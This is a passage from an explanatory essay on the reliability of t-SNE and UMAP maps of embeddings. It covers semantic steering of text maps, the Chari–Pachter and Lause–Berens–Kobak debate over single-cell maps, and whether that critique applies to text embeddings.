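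A second system, from Liu, Krokos and colleagues' *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (2026), makes this practical for larger collections. It calls a language model once to describe all the groups, then combines each description with the average of the user's examples to make a prototype vector. It moves every document that seems to fit a group towards that group's prototype. A run on 5,000 COVID-19 articles cost 2.5 cents, compared with about $32 for running the language model on every article.

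Pulling articles towards the same prototype makes them more similar to each other. Suppose two articles have a similarity of 0.30 with each other and 0.50 with the prototype. If both move halfway towards it, which is roughly the average pull in the experiment, their similarity rises to 0.77. Comparing the steered vectors would therefore seem to confirm what the map shows, so any check has to use the vectors from before steering.

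On the COVID-19 articles, the silhouette score rose from 0.22 to 0.37 and the map looked much tidier, but the share of an article's ten nearest dots that belonged to its own category rose only from 77.9% to 80.2%. About 12% of the articles fitted no group well enough to move. Of the rest, 21%, or roughly 900 articles, best matched the wrong group, and many of these presumably moved towards a category they don't belong to.

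These figures come from simulated users whose groups matched real categories. A real user may start with a mistaken idea, and steering may then produce a map that reflects the mistake. One control would be to steer with randomly chosen groups. If those also produced neat regions, neat regions in the user's map would not support the user's idea.

### The case against the maps

The sharpest dispute over whether these maps are useful is in biology. Single-cell datasets record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and biologists routinely map them with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter argue that these maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

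Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, meaning that the two lists shared fewer than half of their cells on average. Flattening also distorted broader relationships. When they ranked the types of cell by their distance from each other, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ones. They also found that small groups of cells that were all equally close to one another looked the same on the map as groups that were all equally far apart.

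Their most practical example is merging data from two laboratories. Biologists often judge a merging method by whether the cells from both sources mix well on a map. Two methods, MNN and Scanorama, mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on the UMAP maps MNN's cells looked well mixed and Scanorama's looked separate. A biologist who trusted the maps would have preferred MNN for no good reason.

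Chari and Pachter then trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any shape they liked, including an elephant. They scored the elephant on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on the spread. They conclude that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too, and that the maps are "confirmatory bias aids" because they are easy to adjust. They recommend measuring each property of interest directly and drawing a separate figure for it.

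### The case for the maps

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but argue that the scores measure the wrong thing. Both scores concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve, while biologists mostly want to see which cells belong together.

They therefore measured how often a cell's neighbours on the map were the same type as the cell, and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest on the map.

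| Map | Cell type matches that of map neighbours | Original neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | above 90% | above 15%, below 40% |
| PCA and the elephant | below 62% | below 5% |

The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose true types they knew. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

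This is a good answer to the elephant example. The elephant's good scores mainly reveal a weakness in the scoring measures, as did the fake maps made by Machado and colleagues. But Lause and colleagues deliberately didn't address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, so they don't answer the example of the two merging methods.

The two sides' measurements are largely compatible. Both found that the maps lose most exact neighbours, and both reject using the maps for quantitative analysis. They differ on how well a cell's neighbours on the map predict its type. Lause and colleagues found that these neighbours predicted it at least as well as neighbours in the original space, while Chari and Pachter found that they did consistently worse. The two teams used different numbers of neighbours and partly different data, which may explain the disagreement.

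The two research groups also interpret clearer clusters differently. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original space, and suggest that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving. The impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues weaken this argument, because they show that t-SNE can produce equally clear clusters from data that is only very slightly separated.

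### Maps as a source of hypotheses

De Bodt and colleagues side with Lause and colleagues. Their review is not neutral, since Kobak helped lead it and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, is a co-author. They compare a map to a microscope, which reveals things nobody had thought to look for. Anything a map reveals is a hypothesis that researchers have to test with other methods.

They add that maps make published work easier to criticise, because many readers will notice an odd cluster in a figure but few will download a dataset. They also find it unfair that maps attract more criticism than clustering, which forces every item into a category and may distort the data even more.

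Chari and Pachter's alternative works best for someone who already has a question. Probably nobody would have thought to compare Homer with *Hamptophryne* without seeing frogs beside him on a map. Yet successes such as the clusters of retracted papers don't show how often maps mislead, because people rarely publish the leads that failed. To find out, researchers would have to record every hypothesis that a map suggested and count how many survived testing, which neither side reports doing.

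### Does the argument apply to text?

Maps of text use the same algorithms and can lose even more neighbours. The PubMed map kept 6.2% of neighbours, compared with more than 15% for the cell maps, although the PubMed collection is far larger. PCA is a weaker alternative for text than for cells, because its first two directions capture much less of the variation.

Lause and colleagues' main point seems to hold for text. The PubMed map kept most papers in the right field, and the labels came from journal titles, not from clustering the vectors. But the map predicted these labels less accurately than the original vectors did, so flattening didn't clean up the data as it may have done for the cells.

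The argument that the original distances aren't worth preserving is also weaker for text embeddings than for cell data. Nobody designed the distances between cells, whereas contrastive training adjusts an embedding model specifically so that differences in similarity carry information. Some of those differences will still be noise, but discarding them all would discard part of what the model learned.

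The two sides' standards suit different uses of a text map. Someone browsing PubMed for neglected topics needs related papers grouped together, and may not care whether the map matches the vectors exactly. Someone inspecting PubMedBERT needs to know what its vectors contain, so every distortion that Chari and Pachter measured counts as an error, even if it makes the topics clearer.

Text also has a practical advantage: a reader can open two neighbouring articles and see at once that they have nothing obvious in common, which is impossible with two cells. Strange neighbours are therefore easier to notice, but they are also easier to explain away, because almost any two articles share some theme if one looks long enough. A plausible link, such as a Greek poem about frogs, can feel like an explanation before anyone has tested it.
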